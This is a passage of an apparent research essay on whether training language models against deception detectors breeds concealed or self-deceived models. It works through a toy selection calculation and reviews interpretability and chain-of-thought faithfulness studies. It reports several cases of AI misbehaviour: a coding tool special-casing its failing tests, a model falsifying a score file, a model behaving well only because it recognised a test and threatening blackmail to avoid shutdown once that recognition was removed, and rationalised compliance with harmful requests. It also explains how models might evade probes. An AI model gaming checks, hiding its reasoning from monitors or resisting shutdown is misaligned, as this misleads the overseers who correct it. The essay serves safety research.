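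A heavier penalty can even make self-deception emerge sooner. If λ is 1, the self-deceived type overtakes the honest one after about 40 rounds, and the concealed type never leads. A better detector of concealed deception has a similar effect. If λ were 0.5 again and the detector gave the concealed type a reading of 0.60 instead of 0.10, that type would score 0.65, leaving self-deception as the only kind of deception that outscores honesty.

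A type's starting share can matter more than its score for a long time. If the self-deceived type began at one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, it would need about 345 rounds to overtake the concealed type. If its share began at zero, it would stay at zero. Predicting what a real training run will produce therefore requires knowing which kinds of system training can easily reach, as well as which kind would score best.

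### Checking the driving computation

Developers could change the result by adding a check that responds to what drives the assistant's behaviour. Suppose a method traces what causes the assistant to write its tests, detects the cause of weak tests 30% of the time, and deducts one point when it does. The expected penalty is then 0.30, which is more than the self-deceived type's 0.23 lead over the honest type. The self-deceived type's score falls to 0.62, below the honest type's 0.69. The same kind of computation produces the concealed type's tests, so the check lowers its score too, to 0.60.

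False alarms could undo this. If the check also flagged 10% of honest assistants, their score would fall to 0.59 and self-deceiving assistants would score higher again. For honesty to score higher, the penalty for self-deception has to exceed the penalty for honesty by more than 0.23.

Starting early also helps. If developers used the check without false alarms from the first round, the honest type would lead throughout. If they added it at round 60, the honest type would take about 67 more rounds to regain the lead. If they waited until round 115, fewer than two assistants in 100 million would be honest, so any population of realistic size would have no honest assistants left and could not recover.

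Ofria eventually found a similar solution. He stopped relying on the separate test environment, monitored how fast the organisms were actually reproducing and removed those that outpaced their ancestors. He could do this because reproduction rate was easy to measure. The computation that drives a language model's behaviour is much harder to identify, and a model might learn to evade a check on that computation too if the result affected its reward.

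### What the calculation leaves out

Gradient descent changes a single language model step by step, and each change starts from the weights the model already has. There is therefore no population in which a small group of self-deceived assistants could spread. A type of model with a higher score may also be out of reach if every path to it goes through changes that lower the reward.

The calculation fits reward training better if the four types are kinds of reply that one model might write. Cundy and Gleave's training maximised R − βD, reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If D is the KL divergence, the usual measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, the best possible result is

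P(y) ∝ P₀(y) e^(R(y)/β)

where P₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to the reply *y*. Running the calculation for *n* rounds gives the same answer as setting β to 1/*n*. So 32 rounds correspond to a β of about 0.03, and 115 rounds to a β of about 0.009. A strong penalty for drift would stop the process while honest replies were still the most common.

Even this version doesn't clearly separate self-deception from concealment. "I test my code thoroughly" is the same reply whether or not the model believes it, and reward training can't directly favour one internal representation of a reply over another. It could favour the sincere reply only if the model's view of itself varied with its chain of thought. Otherwise the self-model would have to change as a side effect of other updates, or because developers trained the model through the detector.

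### Whether training can reach self-deception

The first argument against the fifth premise is that deception is easy to hide. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning Systems Will Probably Look Like "Training on Interp"* (2026) points out that when developers add a probe's reading to the loss, gradient descent can lower that reading by slightly shifting the representation. The model would still know what it was doing. The result would be concealed deception, and training might never change the self-model.

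In the discussion of *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Byrnes argues that a system that found a way round its detector would still have an accurate model of the situation, but the detector couldn't detect it. He gives the example of some autistic adults who find their innate reactions to other people overwhelming and learn unconscious ways to avoid setting them off. They may lack the instant reaction that others have to someone's anger, but they still know that the person is angry.

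Gradient descent might also produce an honest model. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that training generally finds the solution that is easiest to learn. A detector has to be very robust if defeating it is the only way for a model to do well on a task, but if there is an acceptable alternative, the detector only has to be harder to defeat than the alternative is to learn. The post reports that this approach worked to some extent in earlier research. Accurate detectors also produced overwhelmingly honest models in the experiments Cundy described. For the coding assistant, learning to write proper tests might be easier than learning a new, false view of itself.

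Experiments with false reasoning suggest that training doesn't easily produce a stable deceptive character. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning, which usually had almost the same effect as training on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted what a model knew made it only slightly more dishonest about unrelated things. The post suggests that general deception may require agency, lasting private information, and a history of successful concealment. A system trained over long periods against a detector might come closer to those conditions than these models did.

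The best argument for the fifth premise is that the assistant may start out close to self-deception, so training may not need to create the false self-model. Developers already train assistants to describe themselves as helpful and honest. An assistant could have learned that description, and learned to write weak tests, without connecting the two. It would then simply be mistaken about itself. If the detector fired whenever the assistant began to represent its tests as being for show, training would penalise the beginnings of self-knowledge, and the mistake would persist because correcting it would reduce the assistant's reward.

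In the calculation, this would mean a much larger starting share for the self-deceived type. If 1% of the population were self-deceived at the start, with correspondingly fewer open deceivers, the self-deceived type would overtake the honest one after about 20 rounds, and the concealed type would never lead.

A false self-model might also be simpler than a lie. One participant in the online discussion of CICERO argued that for a system of limited ability, lying takes more capacity than a few habits that make its view of the world less accurate and its messages more convincing. The participant suspected that language models could develop such habits because developers train them both to be truthful and to make a good impression, and these goals often conflict. However, the participant couldn't think of an example.

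A user quoted in the discussion of *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil by prompting* watched the coding tool Claude Code write special cases that made its own failing tests pass without fixing the underlying problem. The tool seemed surprised and embarrassed when the user objected. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes models showing the same sheepishness and then repeating the behaviour as if they had forgotten. This pattern in current assistants could come from a false self-model, from having no stable self-model, or from imitating how people apologise, so it doesn't show that a detector or any other pressure made the self-model false.

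None of these sources measures how often training against a detector leads to self-deception. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* treats even simpler questions as open, including whether researchers could train a new probe that works on a model already trained against an old one, and how much harder a probe is to defeat when training doesn't backpropagate through it. For now, concealment looks easier for training to produce than self-deception when developers backpropagate through the detector. It is less clear which is easier when they only subtract the detector's reading from the reward.

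### The cost of being wrong about oneself

A false self-model could also make a system worse at its work. An assistant that wrongly believes it tests thoroughly may build on code it never properly tested, then waste hours looking for a bug in the wrong place. Critics of the idea that AI systems will deceive people unintentionally expect such problems to grow as the systems take on harder tasks. One compared the systems to investors, who gain an advantage over others by understanding their own biases. If this is right, competition and training should make self-models more accurate over time.

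The calculation can include this objection as a further cost *c* that lowers the self-deceived type's score. Self-deception still beats honesty as long as *c* is below 0.23. But it beats concealed deception only if

c < 0.08λ − 0.02

which is 0.02 when λ is 0.5 and 0.06 when λ is 1. So a small planning cost is enough to make concealment the better strategy, while it takes a much larger one to make honesty better. The objection weakens the case for self-deception in particular, but offers little reassurance about deception in general.

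Supporters of the argument can reply that the error doesn't have to spread. The assistant needs to know whether a given test will catch a given bug, and that knowledge can stay accurate. It rarely needs to know whether it generally tests thoroughly, except when somebody asks. A false answer could do little harm to its planning and still earn reward. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about AI development, a company's safety team similarly wonders whether its model has learned to be honest only about things the evaluation process can check, and whether the model might sometimes lie to itself as humans do.

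How the error stays confined affects whether a detector could find it. If the model gives the false account only when it recognises that an overseer is asking, then it represents something about overseers and what to tell them, and a detector might find that. But the error could depend on the type of question instead. "Do you test thoroughly?" and "Would this test fail if the function returned zero?" might draw on different parts of what the model has learned, without any part tracking who is asking. This is more plausible for short tasks than for long projects, in which the model has to predict how reliable its own work will be next month. Overseers will want the same prediction, so a false answer would affect the model's plans as well as its reports.

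A capable system might also discover the error for itself. Later in Soares's story, the AI translates its solution back into ordinary terms and finds that it already had all the knowledge it needed. It investigates why its earlier reasoning failed and finds that its thoughts don't run normally on some subjects. A self-deceived assistant could similarly find the mismatch between its self-description and its test results. The detector might penalise that discovery during training before it had any effect, but nothing would penalise it afterwards. The assistant could then start to report the truth, or keep making the same claim knowing that it was false.

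## Whether language models' accounts of themselves match what drives them

Experiments show fairly clearly that a language model's account of itself can differ from what drives it. There is less evidence that reward maintains this difference, as self-deception requires. Researchers did not train a model against a detector that read its internal states in any of these experiments.

### How a model adds and how it explains adding

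*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another determined that it must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

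The model probably learned to add and to explain addition separately. Predicting text that contains sums rewards any method that gets them right, while predicting textbooks teaches the model to describe the method people use. Neither kind of training checks the description against the computation. The false explanation is therefore closer to a simple mistake than to self-deception, and the model may not represent its own method at all. Still, the coding assistant's flattering self-description could have arisen in the same way.

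Models have some access to their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal states that went with a concept, added it to a model's states in an unrelated context, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, noticed and named the concept in only about 20% of trials, even at the layer and strength that worked best. It could do this before writing anything related to the concept, so it wasn't inferring the injection from its own words. But noticing an inserted pattern is a different task from knowing why one writes weak tests.

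### The part of a model's internal states that it can report

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal states that a model can put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They drew on global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory that most brain processes run without our awareness and that we become aware of information when it enters a small shared store that many processes can read. They used the theory to describe what information does inside a model, and took no position on whether models have experiences. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes invited responses from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory.

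The researchers' tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words the internal states would make a model more likely to write, either immediately or later. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the internal states *h* would change the states at the final layer, for the same token and later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

They then multiplied the internal states by *J* and by *W*, the table of numbers that the model itself uses to turn its final states into a score for each token:

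scores = W · norm(J h)

Here "norm" is a rescaling step that the model also uses. Averaging over many prompts picks out patterns that tend to make the model output a word in general, rather than in one particular context. The highest-scoring words give a rough list of what the model could write about at that point. Only about 25 of these word patterns are meaningfully active at once, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the internal states. Gurnee and colleagues call this part the J-space, which is roughly the part that the model can report.

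In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "soccer" scored highly in the lens. When they replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern, the model named rugby, so the pattern helped cause the report.

The researchers then tested whether the rest of the internal states could drive a report equally well. They recorded the model's full representation of each concept and split it into a reportable part, which typically held 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They scaled both parts to the same strength, then swapped one concept's part for another's. Swapping the reportable parts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders did so in 5%, and in none once the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the reportable part.

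Gurnee and colleagues found a similar difference in a version of Lindsey's injection test. The model named the concept in most trials when they injected a pattern from the lens, but rarely when they injected only the remainder, even at several times the strength. The high success rate with lens patterns isn't directly comparable with Lindsey's 20%, because Gurnee and colleagues seem to have started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model would only have had to name the concept.

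The reportable part also carries much of the model's silent reasoning. To complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model must first identify the animal as a spider. The word "spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer, and replacing its pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 questions with an unspoken step like this, swapping the reportable part of that step changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers kept the step from re-entering the reportable part.

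Other behaviour seems to bypass this part almost completely. The researchers showed the model passages in Spanish and replaced the Spanish pattern with the French one. The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passages in fluent Spanish.

In another task, the model continued a passage in which every line had about the same width, so it needed to keep track of how many characters it had written. It broke its lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. They found this pattern across eleven passages.

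The researchers also removed the model's most active word patterns throughout a text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero.

### What a detector of reportable thoughts would miss

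A detector that read only the reportable part would have missed the character count in the line-breaking task, even though the count controlled the model's behaviour. The coding assistant's weak tests could come from a similar process. The assistant might have learned which tests tend to pass, and might use what it learned whenever it writes one, without representing "these tests are for show" in a form it could report.

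The usual deception probe reads the whole list of internal states, not just the reportable part. But the instructions that researchers use to build it may well put words like "deceptive" into the reportable part. The probe could learn to rely on those words and do badly when a model misleads people out of habit. Gurnee and colleagues didn't test this, but splitting a deception probe the way they split their concepts would be a fairly easy way to check.

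When someone asked the line-breaking model about the count, the right number entered the reportable part and the model gave it. The model hadn't reported the number earlier only because nobody had asked. In a self-deceived model, the question would bring up a false answer, as happened with addition.

The results also suggest a limit on how complicated self-deceived behaviour could be. If multi-step reasoning depends on the reportable part, a model that worked out a new way to mislead each user would probably leave traces there, though a fixed habit of misleading them might not. Those traces needn't look like deception, however. For the imagined AI in Soares's story, a lens might show words about networks and routes but none about review or trust.

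The lens has detected deliberate misbehaviour in current models. According to Anthropic, "manipulation" appeared in the lens while Claude Opus 4.6 was falsifying a score file instead of earning the score by improving a system. In a model trained to sabotage code, "secretly" and "fraud" appeared on ordinary coding requests. These examples support using such readings in audits, and make it less likely that today's models generally deceive people without representing the deception internally. None of these models had been trained against the lens, so the examples show what misbehaviour looks like before any pressure to hide it.

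One audit found an influence on a model's behaviour that the model hadn't mentioned. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an invented scenario where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never did, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens as it read the emails. When the researchers removed the patterns connected with being in a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test. It would have been inaccurate for the model to say that it refused only on principle, although the audit doesn't show what the model represented about its own reasons.

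Gurnee and colleagues also found that changing what a model would say about itself can change what it does. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour without interruptions also improved, although they had not trained that directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens during uninterrupted tasks, and removing the patterns for those words largely undid the improvement.

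This makes a lasting mismatch between a model's picture of itself and its behaviour somewhat less likely. If the same effect applies to the coding assistant, training it to describe itself as thorough might lead it to write better tests, which would make the flattering description more accurate. The effect may be weaker for habits that don't depend on the part of the model it can report on.

Models also have only partial control over what appears in the lens. When the researchers told models to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared less often than when they told the models to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it. A model that tried to hide a thought might therefore fail. Training could still remove the thought, because it changes the weights and doesn't depend on the model's efforts.

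The lens is only an approximation. In its basic form it covers concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could miss a thought that takes several words to express, such as "My tests are for show."

### The same answer to opposite questions

A chain of thought gives a longer account of how a model reached its answer, and researchers can test whether the answer depended on it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) called reasoning post hoc if the model had settled on its conclusion before writing the reasoning. They cut the reasoning short after each sentence and recorded the answer the model gave at that point. Any sentences that came after the answer stopped changing were probably written after the model had decided. They add that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, meaning that it describes the real reasons correctly. A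 person can also decide first and then explain the decision accurately.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints or errors for the model to follow. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where one answer had to be yes and the other no. They asked models each question ten times and checked whether any consistently gave the same answer to both questions in a pair.

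When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of those, it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Either argument might look acceptable alone, but the model changed its standard between the two questions without saying so.

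The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to questions of that type had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5%. And the question it did worse on had to be the one where this lean pointed to the wrong answer. The results for some of the models were:

| Model | Year of release | Unfaithful pairs |
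|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2024 | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | 2024 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 2025 | 0.04% |

Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the rates shouldn't be read as estimates for current systems. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more faithful, but newer models weren't always. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking contradicted itself about four times as often as the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that came before it. The rates also depend heavily on the quality of the questions. In earlier versions of the study they ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%, and they fell after the researchers removed more of the ambiguous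 questions.

Arcuschin and colleagues think the models often lean towards yes or no before they reason, then write an argument that fits. As evidence, they found that internal states partly encoded the lean before the reasoning began. But changing the order of a question might also change which facts a model recalls, and its reasoning could then honestly reflect those facts. This could explain many of the unfaithful pairs, since in the typical model about half involved different facts and no change of argument. It can't explain another 18%, in which the model used the same facts for both questions but argued differently.

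Reward training doesn't seem necessary for this kind of rationalisation. Llama 3.1 70B, trained only to predict text, gave unfaithful answers to 3.25% of the pairs, compared with 2.09% for a related model trained to act as an assistant. It is also unclear how a false account of itself would have helped a model here, since nobody rewarded it for saying no to both questions. These cases show that written reasoning can leave out an influence on the answer, but they don't show that the model believed its own argument.

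A second experiment in the same study is closer to the case of the coding assistant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working on a problem from the Putnam mathematics competition, tried one example for n = 2, found that it failed, and then claimed that "careful examination" ruled out every larger value, though it had shown no such examination. The claim of thoroughness was false, even though the final answer was correct. When the researchers asked the same model in a separate conversation whether the step was clearly invalid, it said yes.

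The model could evidently recognise the fault, but it may not have done so while writing the solution. It may have known that the proof had a gap and covered it, or it may have produced a phrase that usually appears at that point in a proof. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that developers often reward such models only for the final answer, which gives the models no incentive to write valid steps or admit to shortcuts. They found these shortcuts in models with and without this training, but less often in those with it.

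Some evidence also suggests that training can make models' accounts more accurate. Arcuschin and colleagues cite work by Turpin and others in which training models to admit what had influenced them reduced undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%. If modest training closes the gap between models' accounts and what drives them, reward is unlikely to be strongly maintaining that gap.

### Reasoning that follows the reward

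Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested whether rewarding a model for its answers would distort the reasoning behind them. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for helping with harmful requests. In the other four, it chose between two options, and they rewarded it for preferring the safer, the riskier, the immediate or the delayed one, depending on the setting.

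The model wrote its reasoning and then its answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 16 replies, labelled the highest-scoring one as good and the lowest-scoring one as bad, and trained the model on these labels. They repeated this for ten rounds. In the four choice settings, the reward depended only on which option the model recommended, apart from a small penalty for bad formatting, so good or bad reasoning was not directly rewarded.

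The researchers then gave the model a list of principles that opposed its training. One question offered a choice between a path that might lead to hidden treasure or nothing, and a path certain to lead to some useful tools. The model had learned to prefer safe options, but the principles told it to pick the highest possible payoff and accept risk. It chose the safe path and argued that this followed the principles, because the highest reward was the certainty of finding the tools. A model that had learned to prefer risk twisted the opposite principles in the same way.

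Howe and Carroll had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate how genuine the reasoning was, from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (not genuine at all). In all five settings, the reasoning became less genuine as training went on and the model followed the principles less.

The instructions in the four choice settings probably made the effect look larger, because they came close to asking for a rationalisation. The model had to say what it wanted to do first, then explain how the principles supported its choice, and finally explain how its choice really satisfied any principle that seemed to conflict with it. Howe and Carroll also tried stricter instructions, which told the model to work through the principles without stating its own preference first. It then followed the principles more often, but in most settings its compliance still fell during training.

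The rating model was also unreliable. After the first round of training to prefer safe options, the trained model followed the opposing principles almost 60% of the time, but the rater judged only 45% of its reasoning to be mostly genuine or better. With earlier instructions, the rater had made the opposite mistake, missing about 20% of the motivated reasoning, which the researchers had to use a larger model to find.

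In a few cases the reasoning even persuaded the rater that a wrong answer was right. One question offered a choice between a good sword immediately and a legendary one in a year, and the principles favoured long-term benefit. The trained model chose the immediate sword and said the better one might not be worth the wait. The rater judged this a reasonable reading of the principles and marked the answer correct. When it saw such answers without the reasoning, it recognised that they were wrong. So a false justification could earn reward if developers used a judge like this to score a model during training.

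In the experiment, the model never saw the principles during training, so training can't have rewarded misreading them. The model had acquired a strong preference, and when instructions conflicted with it, the model distorted its reasoning to fit the preference. This gives some support to Pachocki's worry that training a model hard towards a goal can produce motivated reasoning. But it isn't self-deception in the sense that matters here, because the distortion was a side effect and wasn't itself rewarded.

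Howe and Carroll judged the reasoning from its text and didn't examine the model's internal states. The model could have represented the principles correctly and ignored them, or it could have sincerely misread them. They suggest testing whether larger models would report problems with their own reasoning if asked. The test would help distinguish these cases, although a self-deceived model would report no problem.

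### A judgement that changes during the reasoning

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) examined whether self-justifying text affects the model that writes it. The study looked at models that had learned to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code, and then began to help with harmful requests that their original versions refused, even though nobody had tried to trick them. In their reasoning, the models often invented a harmless purpose for the request, such as research or fiction, and then complied.

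The researchers measured how harmful a model took a request to be, using the difference between its internal states when it judged requests harmful and when it judged them safe. This reading fell after a sentence that made excuses for the request. When the researchers regenerated the sentence until it no longer made an excuse, the reading hardly changed. Pushing the internal states back toward harmfulness made the model refuse more often.

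This is closer to self-persuasion than anything in Howe and Carroll's results, because the excuse seems to have changed an assessment that affected what the model did next. But when the researchers asked directly whether the same requests were safe, the models nearly always answered no, so the correct assessment was still recoverable. This resembles the recoverable self-deception in Trivers's theory, except that the models had no one to deceive.

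The false belief was also about the user's purpose, not the model's own aims or reasons, so it doesn't meet the narrower definition of self-deception. The study doesn't show that reward created the excuses, either. The model that Yong and Bach analysed internally had learned from worked examples, although they saw the same behaviour in some models trained only with reinforcement learning. Adding a few examples of careful safety reasoning to the training restored most of the refusals. The retrained model still made excuses fairly often, but no longer acted on most of them.

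### Traces of the real cause in the internal states

Looking inside models as they rationalise can partly test the idea that self-deception would leave a detector nothing to find. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, did this with Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. They asked the models multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks covering general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense, each with and without a hint. The hint was a suggestion from an expert, an earlier answer that the researchers had written in the model's name, or a label in the formatting that marked one option as correct.

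If *h* is the option that the hint favoured, they classed the model's reasoning as motivated when

answer without hint ≠ h, and answer with hint = h

and as aligned when the model chose *h* both times. In either case the model may write a plausible argument for *h*, so a reader who sees only the hinted version can't easily tell which it is. For the expert and formatting hints, the researchers also left out replies whose reasoning contained words that gave the hint away.

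They trained probes on the internal states to distinguish the two, and compared them with GPT-5 nano, a small model that read the prompt, the full reasoning and the answer. Probes that read the internal states before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano. Probes that read them at the end did better, though only slightly for Llama. In a harder test, the early probes had to pick out the motivated cases from all the others, including those where the model would resist the hint. They scored between 0.65 and 0.82, where guessing scores 0.5, so they gave a useful warning but made many mistakes.

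The models' written reasoning left out what had changed their answers, but probes could still detect it in their internal states better than guessing would. This suggests that the truth doesn't disappear from a model's internal states when it rationalises.

What a detector finds can depend heavily on when it reads the internal states. In a separate test, Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to identify which option the hint had favoured. When Qwen answered general knowledge questions that came with an expert's suggestion, probes on the best layers were 99% accurate at the start of the reasoning and 95% accurate at the end, but close to the 25% expected from guessing in the middle. A detector that read those layers only in the middle would have found almost no trace of the hint.

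However, the probes' success doesn't show whether these models knew why they had changed their answers. The hint was in the prompt, so it is unsurprising that the models represented it, and the probes could succeed by detecting how strongly it was affecting the answer. A model could carry that signal without representing "I chose this because of the hint". Concealment and self-deception would both leave such a signal, since the real cause still has to operate somewhere in the model. The result therefore counts against the claim that self-deception would be undetectable in a model's internal states.

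Some of the cases the researchers classed as motivated may also have been reasonable. An expert's opinion is evidence, and a person unsure of an answer might sensibly follow it, but the explanation should still have mentioned the expert. Other answers may have changed simply because the prompt did, since small changes in wording can tip a model that is close to undecided.

Mirtaheri and Belkin knew which influence to test for, a hint, so they could label their examples by asking the question again without it and checking whether the answer changed. Researchers have no equally simple way to remove a general tendency to write weak tests, or an unknown aim, and see what the model would have done without it. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes also played no part in training, so nothing had pushed the models to make these signals weaker or harder to read.

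## Where the analogy with evolution breaks down

None of these experiments both rewarded a model for misleading people and used a detector to read its internal states during training, so the argument still relies heavily on the comparison with human evolution. Some differences between human evolution and AI training make self-deception less likely in an AI system than in a person, some make it more likely, and the effect of others depends on what developers do.

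### What listeners and overseers can observe

People trying to spot a liar can't observe his thoughts, so they rely on his face, voice, story and what they know about his past conduct. *The Natural Selection of Private and Inner Speech* describes an arms race that starts from this limit. People who talked to themselves aloud could give away selfish plans, which favoured planning in silence. Others then had to infer motives from facial expressions, gaze and signs of anxiety, which favoured deceptive body language and eventually hiding one's motives from oneself. This account is speculative, but it fits the idea that self-deception helps people because others can judge their motives only from outward signs.

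Developers can, at least in principle, read a language model's unspoken thoughts, because they can record every internal state, including those that cause the coding assistant to write weak tests. When a person hides a motive from himself, other people can detect it only through his conduct. When a model has a false self-model, developers may still be able to find the motive in its other internal states.

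Smith and Chughtai (2025) describe a similar and common view, that only interpretability can help detect strategic deception, because a sufficiently capable schemer would behave almost exactly like an honest model. The same reasoning applies to a self-deceived model.

Nobody can yet reliably read the causes of a model's behaviour, and most detectors look for signs of lying instead. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute think developers could probably train a model with a misaligned goal that it isn't aware enough of to report, even if it were honest. They conclude that audits should look directly for bad goals as well as for lies.

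Access to internal states makes self-deception less likely only if developers use it to find what drives the model's behaviour and act on what they find. If they train only against signs of lying, the model is in much the same position as a human liar facing an observant neighbour.

### Why lies show

Human liars give themselves away through fear, overcontrol and mental effort, and self-deception relieves them of all three. A language model has no obvious reason to fear discovery and no face to control, so mental effort is the one it most plausibly shares with human liars.

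A standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, whether or not what it writes is true. So if lying takes extra effort, the model should write more before it answers. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) tested this with 210 multiple-choice questions. They told three models to play a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who answers without caring what is true, and counted the reasoning tokens.

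Playing a liar took about 11% more reasoning than playing a truth-teller in Gemma (leaving out replies with no reasoning), about twice as much in GPT-OSS and about three times as much in Qwen. This looks like the human pattern, but the extra reasoning may come from working out how to play an unusual role, not from suppressing the truth. Morales and colleagues expected a third role, someone who doesn't care about the truth, to need the least reasoning, because such a person has no need to work out the truth or suppress it. But this role took 29% more reasoning than lying in Qwen and about as much as lying in the other two models. GPT-OSS gave the correct answer 76% of the time in this role and still wrote about twice as much reasoning as when it played a truth-teller.

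Lying may instead be difficult for a model because lies are unstable. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something, such as a raise that depended on hiding that a teammate had done the work. Models that recommended the deceptive option often switched to the honest one when the researchers reworded the dilemma, ran it again or added random noise to the models' internal states. Honest recommendations changed much less often. Longer reasoning also made the models more honest, whereas people tend to become less honest when they have time to think.

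A lie that easily turns into a confession is an unreliable way to earn reward, and a false belief might be more reliable. But Yuan and colleagues measured what models recommended, not lies the models told about themselves. The models also chose honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer immediately, so their deceptive answers may have been unstable partly because they were less typical. Training that rewarded deception might make lies stable without changing what the model believed.

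Self-deception also helps people by making them sound more confident, but models may not need to believe a claim to sound confident about it. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely each of their answers was to be true and, separately, how firmly they could defend it if challenged. When their answers were deceptive, models typically reported more confidence in defending them than in their truth. When readers compared deceptive answers, 78% of the time they said they would be more likely to follow the one the model was readier to defend. Further training could make a model readier to defend deceptive answers without a matching rise in how likely it said they were to be true.

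Christiano's explanation of human self-deception depends on our limited ability to lie, and models may not have that limitation. A model that can already sound confident when it lies gains less from believing what it says. Asad and colleagues relied on the models' own reports, though, so their measures don't directly establish what the models believed.

Suppose that λ is the weight of the detector in training, *L* is its average reading for knowing lies and *S* is its average reading for sincere false claims. If *e* is the effort that self-deception saves and *c* is the harm that the false belief does to the model's work, then self-deception beats ordinary lying by

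λ(L − S) + e − c

For people, *e* is probably positive, and listeners supply the first term without anyone building a detector. For a model, *e* may be close to zero. If developers also keep the detector out of training, λ is zero and only −*c* remains, so self-deception does worse than lying. AI systems may therefore lack the main benefit that people get from self-deception, unless developers create it by training against a detector.

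Even with a detector in training, self-deception offers no benefit if the detector also misses knowing lies. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms, which are models given a known fault so that researchers can study it. One assumed that every user was a woman, used feminine word forms when translating the user's words into French, and, when asked, denied having any information about the user's gender. The models' written reasoning showed that they knew they were concealing something.

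The detectors that read internal states or token probabilities had median accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that the researchers had prompted (guessing scores 0.5). Their medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on models that had learned to lie through training. Nobody had trained these models against a detector, so learning to lie through training may have been enough to make their lies hard to detect. A model gains nothing by believing its lies if *L* is already about as low as *S*.

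An accurate detector would change this. In experiments on human lie detection, listeners believed true statements only 8 percentage points more often than lies. A detector that caught 90% of a model's lies and wrongly flagged 10% of its sincere statements would create a gap of 80 points. A person can also learn to control her nerves while knowingly lying, but a detector that responds to a model's internal representation of an intention to mislead would leave the model fewer ways to lie knowingly without being caught. The source of the cues therefore makes self-deception less likely in general, but could make it more likely when developers train against a very good detector of insincerity.

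### Who does the detecting

The human ability to detect lies evolved alongside the ability to tell them, and the same people often did both. Nobody designed lie detection or could decide to switch it off. McNally and Jackson argue that the conditional rules people use to enforce cooperation themselves make deception advantageous, because a deceiver can get the benefits of cooperation without contributing. If our ancestors had stopped checking on one another, open cheats would have exploited them.

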